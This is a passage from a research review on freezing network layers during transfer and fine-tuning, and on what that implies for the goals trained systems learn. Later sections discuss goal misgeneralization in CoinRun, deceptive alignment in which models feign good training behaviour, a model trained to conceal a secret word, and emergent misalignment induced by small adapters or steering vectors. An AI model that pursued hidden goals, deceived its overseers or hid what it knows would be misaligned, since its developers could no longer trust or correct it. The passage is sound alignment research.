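Both tasks in this study consist of naming things in photographs, and each network took over nine days to train, so there were few runs per layer. The co-adaptation result also has little bearing on methods such as Freeze Training, in which the higher layers keep their weights. Other researchers have since applied the same design and controls outside image recognition, as in *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018).

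#### Speech in another language

Speech recognition networks have adapted well to a change of language. In *The effect of task and training on intermediate representations*, Thompson, Bengio and Schönwiesner (2019) trained networks with nine convolutional and three fully connected layers to recognise the sounds of English or Dutch. Networks that started from weights trained on the other language and then followed the bottom-up schedule of Freeze Training did better than both networks that went through Freeze Training from random weights and transferred networks in which every layer kept training.

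Under this schedule, the lower layers had little time to learn the new language. In the Dutch-to-English network, they still resembled the Dutch network's lower layers more than the English network's. The layer just below the output differed most from both networks. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the advantage arose in that layer, although a difference in similarity cannot establish this.

Random lower layers also reduced accuracy less than they did in the image network. Accuracy declined gradually as more layers stayed random, and approached zero only when just the output layer was trained. The loss of accuracy from unsuitable lower layers evidently depends on the data and the design of the network.

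*Effects of Layer Freezing on Transferring a Speech Recognition System* (2021) reports that when an English recogniser was retrained on German and Swiss German, freezing the lowest two or three layers gave the best results for both. But these languages are closely related to English, and freezing tends to help when there is little new data because it leaves fewer weights to overfit.

### Retraining only the last layer

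Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, froze every layer except the output layer. They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images, the bird appears on its matching background of water or land, so a classifier can do well by using the background.

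They trained networks as usual on such data, then replaced the output layer with a new one trained on a small set in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Worst group" is the combination of label and cue on which the network was least accurate.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Mean, before | Mean, after |
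|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

The fixed layers thus contained features that the old output layer had underused. The new output layer had somewhat lower average accuracy because the cue helps on data like the original training set. The results were competitive with Group DRO, a method that trains the whole network and requires a group label for every training example.

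However, all these networks had been pretrained on broad data, the image networks on ImageNet and the text networks on books and Wikipedia. ImageNet includes many kinds of bird, so the networks may have had suitable features before they were trained on Waterbirds. In one version of Waterbirds, the background matched the bird in every training image. The network trained on it still classified 94% of the worst group correctly when tested with a plain grey background. Pretraining is a likely reason, since the network could have classified every training image from the background alone.

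Another set of experiments used networks without pretraining. Each image had an easy top half, a handwritten 0 or 1, and a harder bottom half, which showed a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck. The bottom half always matched the label, while the top half matched it in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. Kirichenko and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on the output of the last convolutional layer to classify the bottom half.

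At 95% and 99%, this worked almost as well as a network trained without the easy cue, for all three kinds of image. At 100%, the original networks relied entirely on the digit on top and got every image in the worst group wrong. The linear classifier could still recover the lower digits and the clothing with high accuracy, but not the cars and trucks.

Broad pretraining is therefore not always necessary. The pattern also fits the calculation above, in which a cue that is right 99% of the time leaves some pressure to learn the complex feature and a perfect cue leaves none. But the hidden layers in these networks kept training until the end. The networks may have learned the feature that separates cars from trucks long after the one for digits, and freezing the lower layers in between might have kept them from learning it.

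Networks trained on photographs tend to classify objects by texture, whereas people mostly go by shape. When Kirichenko and colleagues kept an ImageNet network's features fixed and retrained only the last layer on images with altered textures, the share of decisions based on shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. A network trained from the start on such images reached 81.4%, so the fixed features allowed only part of the possible shift toward shape.

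### Features that training suppresses

Training can also make a feature harder to recover than it was in the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained small fully connected networks on 32-bit strings. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which depends on whether bits differ from one another (the XOR function). The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

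The researchers then tried to read both features from the last hidden layer. They could recover the easy feature even when it was useless for the task, but the hard feature only when the network was using it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so the failure was not just due to using a linear decoder. The individual input bits could still be read with about 80% accuracy. If two bits can each be read with 80% accuracy and the errors are independent, whether they differ can be read with only $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ accuracy. Partial loss of the individual bits can therefore make a complex feature almost unreadable.

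In a second set of experiments, image networks learned to classify objects by shape, texture or colour. Features irrelevant to the task became less readable than in the untrained network, though they could still be read with above-chance accuracy. When two features predicted the label equally well, the networks kept the one that was easier to read before training, and the other sometimes became less readable than it had been in the untrained network. In AlexNet, the irrelevant features were most readable in the last convolutional layer and less readable in the fully connected layers above it, so freezing those upper layers too would leave fewer of these features available to a new objective.

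Kirichenko and colleagues found hard features in more cases than Hermann and Lampinen did, which may be because the tasks differed. In Kirichenko and colleagues' task, the hard feature always predicted the correct label, which provides a stronger training signal than a feature that is correct 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen also trained their networks on only 256 strings.

Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to output both an easy and a hard feature. In their similarity analysis, its representation closely resembled that of a network trained on the easy feature alone. If similarity curves are used to decide when to freeze a layer, the layer could therefore look settled while it is still learning a hard feature that a later objective might need.

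### When the inputs change

Freezing the lower layers is a poor choice when the task stays the same but the images look different. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, adapted trained networks to new data by tuning only some of their layers. Across seven tasks, the best layers to tune depended on how the data had changed. For corrupted images, training only the lowest few layers worked best.

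Suppose the first layer computes $\sigma(Wx)$ and a corruption replaces every input $x$ with $Mx$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix. Changing $W$ to $WM^{-1}$ restores the layer's old output exactly, so the higher layers don't need to change. If the first layer is frozen, the higher layers receive distorted features and must be trained to use them.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised two-layer network, tuning only the first layer can do better than tuning both. They argue that this is because updating more weights on a small dataset can erase useful information from pretraining. The features worth protecting are therefore sometimes in the upper layers.

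### Changing a language model's objective and back

In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) temporarily changed the training objective of an encoder, a language model that reads text in both directions and usually trains by filling in hidden words. They trained a French encoder with 150 million parameters to predict the next word from the preceding ones on 10 billion tokens of biomedical text, then returned to hidden words for another billion tokens. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on hidden words throughout, with the same text and computation.

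The models differed most distinctively in the lowest 8 of their 22 layers, where the CKA difference between them was 5 to 44 times the difference between two hidden-word runs with different random seeds. In the middle and higher layers, the two differences were about the same. The ratios are high partly because the lower layers vary so little from seed to seed. But the lower-layer difference between the models remained when the researchers made the return phase much longer.

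They then repeated the detour with some layers frozen. The scores are averages over eight French medical tasks, where 100 would be perfect.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Hidden words throughout | 58.9 |
| Detour, all layers trained | 61.6 |
| Detour, lowest 8 layers frozen during it | 59.3 |
| Detour, next 7 layers frozen during it | 61.2 |
| Detour, lowest 8 layers frozen only after it | 61.2 |

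Freezing the lowest layers during the detour removed most of its benefit, and the difference from training on hidden words throughout was no longer statistically significant. So the lower layers of a finished model could still change in response to a new objective, and most of the improvement depended on that change.

The scores measure later performance on medical tasks, so the experiment does not show that the frozen layers prevented the model from learning to predict the next word. The text also changed from general French to medical French. Touchent and de la Clergerie did not freeze the lowest layers in the hidden-word run, so some of the loss may come from the new vocabulary rather than the new objective. The detour also helped less, by 0.3 to 0.8 points, in English, where the original model had probably already seen medical text.

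Copying the lowest layers from the detour model into the other model did not transfer the benefit. On one task, copying them lowered the other model's score from 32.8 to 31.9, while the full detour model scored 39.9. As in Yosinski and colleagues' control, the layers seem to have adapted to one another.

An earlier training objective can have its main lasting effect in the middle layers rather than the lower ones. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 14-layer model on formal logical derivations, then on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, with all layers trainable. Measured by CKA, the final model differed mainly in its middle layers from a model trained only on text. It also scored 87.4% on a set of simple language tasks, compared with 77.3% for the text-only model. The researchers replaced the input embedding between the two stages, which may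 have forced the lowest layers to adapt more and retain less of their earlier training.

### Frozen weights whose inputs still change

Frozen weights above a trainable layer can still receive changing inputs. In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) distinguishes between frozen neurons that still receive input from trainable neurons and frozen neurons whose connections from trainable neurons have been cut. Connections from frozen to trainable neurons can stay, so the new task can reuse the frozen features.

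Aguilar trained a small convolutional network to recognise 100 classes of objects, then retrained it on photographs of house numbers. With 70% of the neurons frozen and their inputs from trainable neurons cut, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on the old task and reached about 81% on the new one. Training all the weights at a much lower learning rate kept only 32.6% on the old task. Aguilar chose which neurons to freeze by how much they contributed to the next layer. Without the cuts, this was no better than freezing neurons at random.

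Cutting connections is harder in transformers because their layers share the residual stream. For these models, Aguilar froze the attention weights and about a third of the MLP weights. Aguilar chose the MLP weights whose updates were likely to disturb the output most, judging by the size of their inputs and how much their outputs affected later computation.

A language model with 1.7 billion parameters then learned 150 invented facts and recalled 99% of them, about as many as when all its weights were trained. On the hardest of three general tests, it scored 50%, compared with 58% before training and 26% after full training. Guessing would give about 25%. A vision transformer that learned to recognise three-dimensional shapes also kept more of its ability on photographs (44%) than when the same number of MLP weights were frozen at random (19%). Accuracy on the new task was 88–89% with either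 selection.

These results show that training for a new objective may require changing only some of a network's weights. They are weaker evidence about fixed lower layers, because Aguilar left trainable weights throughout the network. Learning 150 facts is also a small change compared with learning to use a different kind of feature.

### Which new objectives the fixed layers allowed

Fixed lower layers worked well when the inputs stayed similar and the new objective needed features the network had already learned. Examples include classifying other classes of photographs, switching to a closely related language, and predicting the same labels without a misleading cue. In the last case, the network often retained enough information even with all its hidden layers fixed. The number of frozen layers mattered more for a more distant task, such as going from man-made objects to natural ones.

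Keeping layers fixed impaired adaptation to corrupted images and removed most of the benefit of temporarily changing a language model's objective. Fixed layers may also be a problem when the new objective depends on a hard feature that the old task did not need, though the evidence for this is indirect. Hermann and Lampinen could not recover such features from trained networks even with nonlinear decoders, but they did not freeze the lower layers and train new higher ones for a different task.

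In nearly all of these experiments, the fixed layers had first finished training on a broad task. The results may not apply to layers frozen partway through their original training, as soon as a similarity curve flattens. One could test this by freezing the lower layers at several checkpoints while a simple feature still predicts most labels, finishing training, and then retraining the higher layers on examples in which only a more complex feature is reliable.

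## What follows for the goals a trained system learns

If lower layers settle early, they might fix a system's learned objective before training has shown which objective its developers intended. In the earlier maze example, every exit is green. Networks learn simple features first, so the lower layers learn to detect green patches before anything more specific to exits. The lower layers then settle, and the higher layers learn to steer using their output. When later mazes also contain green plants, the network keeps heading for green things.

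The argument has three premises:

- The settled layers lack the features that define the intended goal.
- Later training cannot add those features, either by changing the settled layers or by computing the features higher up.
- Behaviour stays tied to the proxy even if better features become available.

If the features are missing and training cannot supply them, the network cannot tell exits from plants, whatever its higher layers do. But behaviour may also follow the proxy when better features are available, in which case the lower layers are not the cause. Researchers therefore cannot treat a persistent proxy as evidence of a limit in the lower layers without finding out what those layers contain.

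### The agent that runs past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced proxies of this kind in video games. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

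Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. One treats the system as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, and the other as a device that follows fixed rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while the agent explanation makes its trajectories more probable. The probability of each possible goal is then

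$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is how plausible that goal was beforehand. They computed this in a small grid world. A policy that went to the goal's old location came out as an agent with probability 0.9999, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when started elsewhere scored 0.07.

This definition depends only on behaviour, so we cannot use it to locate a goal in any layer. Several goals can also fit the same trajectories. For example, a CoinRun agent that runs right might be heading for the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

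The agent also had a critic, which estimates future reward during training. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. One training run therefore produced two proxies, running right and being at the wall. If the critic and the part that chooses actions share their lower layers, as in many agents of this type, the same features supported both proxies, and the lower layers did not determine which one each part learned.

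In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so agents earned the same reward whether they aimed for the coin or the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test. This was a weak incentive, because if an agent that always runs right hits half of the randomly placed coins, aiming for the coin earns only $0.02 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.1$ more per level, or about 1% of the maximum. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough.

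In another game, a maze with a piece of cheese, it was harder to keep agents from learning the proxy. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Agents trained with the cheese in varying positions around the corner still relied on location unless those positions covered quite a large region.

These agents trained on the varied levels throughout, so the results show how to prevent a proxy from forming, but not whether training can remove one after the lower layers have settled. Langosco and colleagues also did not examine individual layers, so it remains unknown whether the agents that ignored the coin could distinguish it from the scenery.

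### Path dependence and deceptive alignment

Writers on AI alignment have discussed the lasting influence of early learning mainly as path dependence. Hebbar and Hubinger define this in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. They suggest that features learned early can "screen off" later ones that would do the same job.

Hebbar and Hubinger sketch how the order in which a network learns features might affect the final result. Suppose feature A makes C easier to learn, B makes D easier, and a network can have only one of C and D. Whether it learns A or B first then determines which of C and D it gets. But if a later component E destroys both C and D, the early difference does not matter. The lasting effect of early differences therefore depends largely on whether circuits, the groups of connected neurons that carry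 out particular computations, survive to the end of training. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that more efficient general-purpose circuitry develops late and replaces many of them.

They say they are mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. Readers of their post offered evidence on both sides. One pointed out that reinforcement learning often gives quite different results with different random seeds. Another pointed out that language models of many sizes suddenly form induction heads, which help them continue repeated patterns, at around the same point in training.

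This argument is about features and circuits and does not rely on lower layers settling first. A feature learned early in a high layer could screen off another feature there. Conversely, a lower layer could settle early on features that serve several goals equally well.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) considers models that perform well in training only because doing so serves some other goal. In his account of path-dependent training, a model first picks up rough proxies, such as going right in CoinRun. As its knowledge of the world improves, the model comes to represent the training objective more accurately than its proxies do. Training can then replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own representation of the objective, or it can turn them into long-term goals, which the model pursues by doing what training rewards. Hubinger thinks the second change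 is easier. After that change, the proxies no longer affect performance in training, so they remain as they are.

This argument supports persistent proxies but contradicts the first premise of the argument from early settling. Hubinger assumes that training becomes demanding enough for the model to fully understand the intended objective. The model then has the relevant features and uses them to perform well, but they do not determine what it ultimately pursues. Hubinger also expects deceptive alignment if training reaches the same simple solution whatever path it takes, in which case early features play no part. He leans slightly towards this second picture. Neither picture requires the layers to settle in a particular order.

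In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk objected that a model's proxies and its knowledge of the world would probably use the same representations. As the model's representation of the objective improved, its goals could then shift smoothly towards that objective, and no large mismatch would build up. He also doubted that turning proxies into long-term goals is a simple change, since the model must first be able to plan that far ahead.

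Research on the order in which networks learn functions does not settle which goals a trained system will learn. In a review of papers on the biases of gradient descent, Quintin Pope points out that with the neural tangent kernel, it is easy to rank functions by frequency but much harder to rank them by, say, how much they would incline a network to like geese. He sees the main obstacle as translating the mathematics into behaviours such as deception or seeking power. Explanations of bottom-up convergence based on frequency face the same obstacle. "Head for the exit" and "head for green things" have no obvious frequencies to compare, and a network's preference between them may depend on what it learned from earlier data.

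### A wrong answer from a model that represents the right one

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether a model that behaves wrongly lacks the features for behaving correctly. They fine-tuned eight language models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on twelve sets of true-or-false questions, one set at a time. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob".

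For example, one set of questions asked whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. In Bob's contexts, the models learned to answer based only on whether the second sentence contained a negative word such as "no" or "never". Such words are a proxy in the usual sense, since they often occur with contradiction.

The researchers then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's contexts and applied them in Bob's. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance. In the middle layers, the probes usually tracked the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when trained only on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested on hard ones in Bob's.

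In the higher layers, probes trained in Alice's contexts sometimes followed the model's wrong output in Bob's. But those layers still encoded the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on the true answers in Bob's contexts, it reached an AUROC of about 0.86 even in the final layer, almost the same as in Alice's. The direction that encoded the answer differed between the two contexts, so a probe trained in one could misread it in the other.

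The lowest layers gave little signal of any kind. Several of the models belong to the Pythia family, in which lower layers settle first, so the first premise looks true here. But early settling matters only if the settled layers lose information that the higher layers need, and in these models they preserved enough for the higher layers to compute the answer.

However, the training of these models favored keeping the correct answer. They had already learned a great deal in pretraining, and during fine-tuning they still had to answer correctly whenever Alice's name appeared. Training an agent only with the coin at the end of the level imposes no such requirement. Most of the models were also fine-tuned through small additions to frozen weights, and probes transferred slightly less well after full fine-tuning (the best probe recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76%). The true-or-false answers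 show that a model can represent one answer and produce another, but they don't show that it has a goal.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) give another example of a model whose statements were a poor guide to what it represented. They trained the model to describe a secret word without stating it, and recovered the word both from the model's activations and by questioning the model.

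Networks sometimes lose the better feature, as Hermann and Lampinen's did. Whether the first premise holds may therefore depend on the particular goal and proxy, even within the same network.

### Undoing early experience by resetting the last layers

In reinforcement learning, the effects of early training can also persist because the agent's behaviour determines which data it collects. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that overfit their first experiences and then learned poorly from later ones.

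In their most extreme test, they trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the first 100 data points, they updated its network 100,000 times on those points alone and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

The data it collected was not the main problem. In a separate experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step also performed badly. The researchers gave its stored experience to a fresh copy of the network, which quickly learned to do well from the same data that the old network could not use.

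The remedy was to reset some layers to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. The scores in the table are averages over the middle half of the results, and the Atari games and control tasks use different scales.

| Algorithm | Tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| DrQ | Simulated bodies, from images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |
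| SAC | Simulated bodies, from physical measurements | All | 501 | 656 |

In the Atari games, resetting only the last of the five layers worked best. The other four kept what they had learned from early experience, and the agent still improved. If early training did its lasting damage in the lower layers, one would expect the opposite. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that much of what the agent has learned about Atari is in its representations, which are worth keeping.

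However, the lower layers kept training after each reset. The new last layer sent them different error signals, so they may have improved as well. The result shows that the lower layers did not need to be reset, but not that their existing features were sufficient. The researchers reset the whole network for SAC, so SAC's improvement cannot be traced to particular layers.

The experiments also measured reward, which doesn't show what goal an agent learned. An agent can score badly because it pursues the wrong outcome or is bad at pursuing the right one, and overfitting to 100 data points looks more like the latter. In one task that rewards balancing a pole, an agent without resets made no progress even though about 2% of its stored trajectories reached the goal. That agent failed to learn from reward, whereas the CoinRun agent learned well from reward but did something else when the coin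 was moved.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a case in which later learning corrected a misgeneralized goal. One agent trained with the coin at the end of the level, then continued learning in levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. It reportedly went for the coin. If so, the earlier training had not prevented the agent from learning the intended goal, though this does not show which layers had to change.

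None of these experiments freezes an agent's lower layers, changes the reward, and tests which goal carries over to new environments. CoinRun would suit this test. Researchers could freeze the lower layers of standard agents at different points in training, then train the remaining layers with a reward for collecting randomly placed coins. If agents frozen early kept missing coins while agents frozen late learned to collect them, the frozen layers would probably be the obstacle. Freezing the same number of higher layers instead would help rule out the possibility that the agents had too few trainable weights.

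### When the proxy persists without any freezing

Training can leave a proxy in place even when every layer is free to change. Pope describes examples from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* in which a network learned a simple feature that classified its data imperfectly, then memorised the exceptions. A slightly more complex feature would have classified everything correctly. Pope continued such a run for 2.5 million steps, with a penalty on large weights, and saw no sudden late switch to the better feature.

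Memorising the exceptions makes the proxy very stable. In the earlier example, where the proxy was right 95% of the time, only the misleading examples pulled the network towards the complex feature, with a strength of 0.0475. Once the network has memorised those examples well enough to give the right label a probability of 95%, that pull falls to $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, a nineteenth of its earlier value.

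Here the third premise holds regardless of early settling. The network could still learn, but its training data no longer put much pressure on it to change. This suggests that such a proxy should be vulnerable to new exceptions that the network has not memorised. These restore the original pressure, provided that some of the complex feature is already present for training to strengthen.

### Broad changes in behaviour from one layer

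Experiments with language models show that behaviour can also change substantially while nearly all the weights stay fixed. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), this happens across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely.

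Even a very small trained addition can be enough. A rank-1 adapter leaves a layer's weights $W$ frozen and adds a single product of two trained vectors, $a$ and $b$:

$$W'x = Wx + s\,b\,(a^{\mathsf T}x),$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. The vector $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and $b$ is the one direction in which it can shift the layer's output. If it is the only adapter, all the layers below compute exactly what they did before.

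In *Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025), adapters at a single layer were enough to produce emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Steering vectors, which are fixed directions added to a layer's activations, reproduced it only partly. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector trained on one harmful example made harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely.

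Models with fixed lower layers could therefore still learn very different behaviour. This is evidence that settled layers do not commit a language model to one way of acting, at least after broad pretraining. But the models could probably represent both good and bad advice before fine-tuning, so the experiments do not show whether a model with fixed lower layers could learn a goal for which it had no suitable features.

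They also do not show that the models acquired a new goal. A model might give harmful advice because it pursues harm, or because the adapter makes it imitate a careless or malicious speaker. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found no strong sign of misalignment on a test of compliance with harmful requests, even though their models gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A general aim of causing harm would probably have affected the models' responses to both kinds of prompt.

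Rao and colleagues also found that an apparently lasting effect of training can have a trivial cause, in this case a difference in the length of the training answers. They trained adapters for a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice seemed to have no effect, as if the safe phase had made the model resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

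The direction in which the adapter's weights were moving changed sharply at about step 200 of the first phase, as in earlier work, but not in the later phases, so these changes in direction did not reliably indicate changes in behaviour. Internal measurements taken during training may therefore not show when, or whether, a learned objective has changed.

A model's state before fine-tuning seems to affect its later alignment more than the route fine-tuning takes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong case in which a model behaved better overall at a similar or lower training loss. However, a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is compatible with pretraining having a lasting influence, but it does not show that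 the influence comes from the lower layers in particular.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the components responsible for misaligned answers. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial and sports advice, with adapters throughout the network. In each copy, they picked the five attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contributed most to a direction associated with misaligned answers. They then replaced the outputs of those heads with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

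| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads were all in layers 17 to 22 of 36, counting from zero, and three were chosen in every copy. This places part of the cause of the behaviour around the middle of the network, though the test used only nine prompts. The lower layers may also have been involved. Haseeb and Tahir measured the direction at layer 23, where it was easy to trace, and ranked heads by their direct or indirect effect on that layer. They caution that this does not identify where the misalignment first arises.
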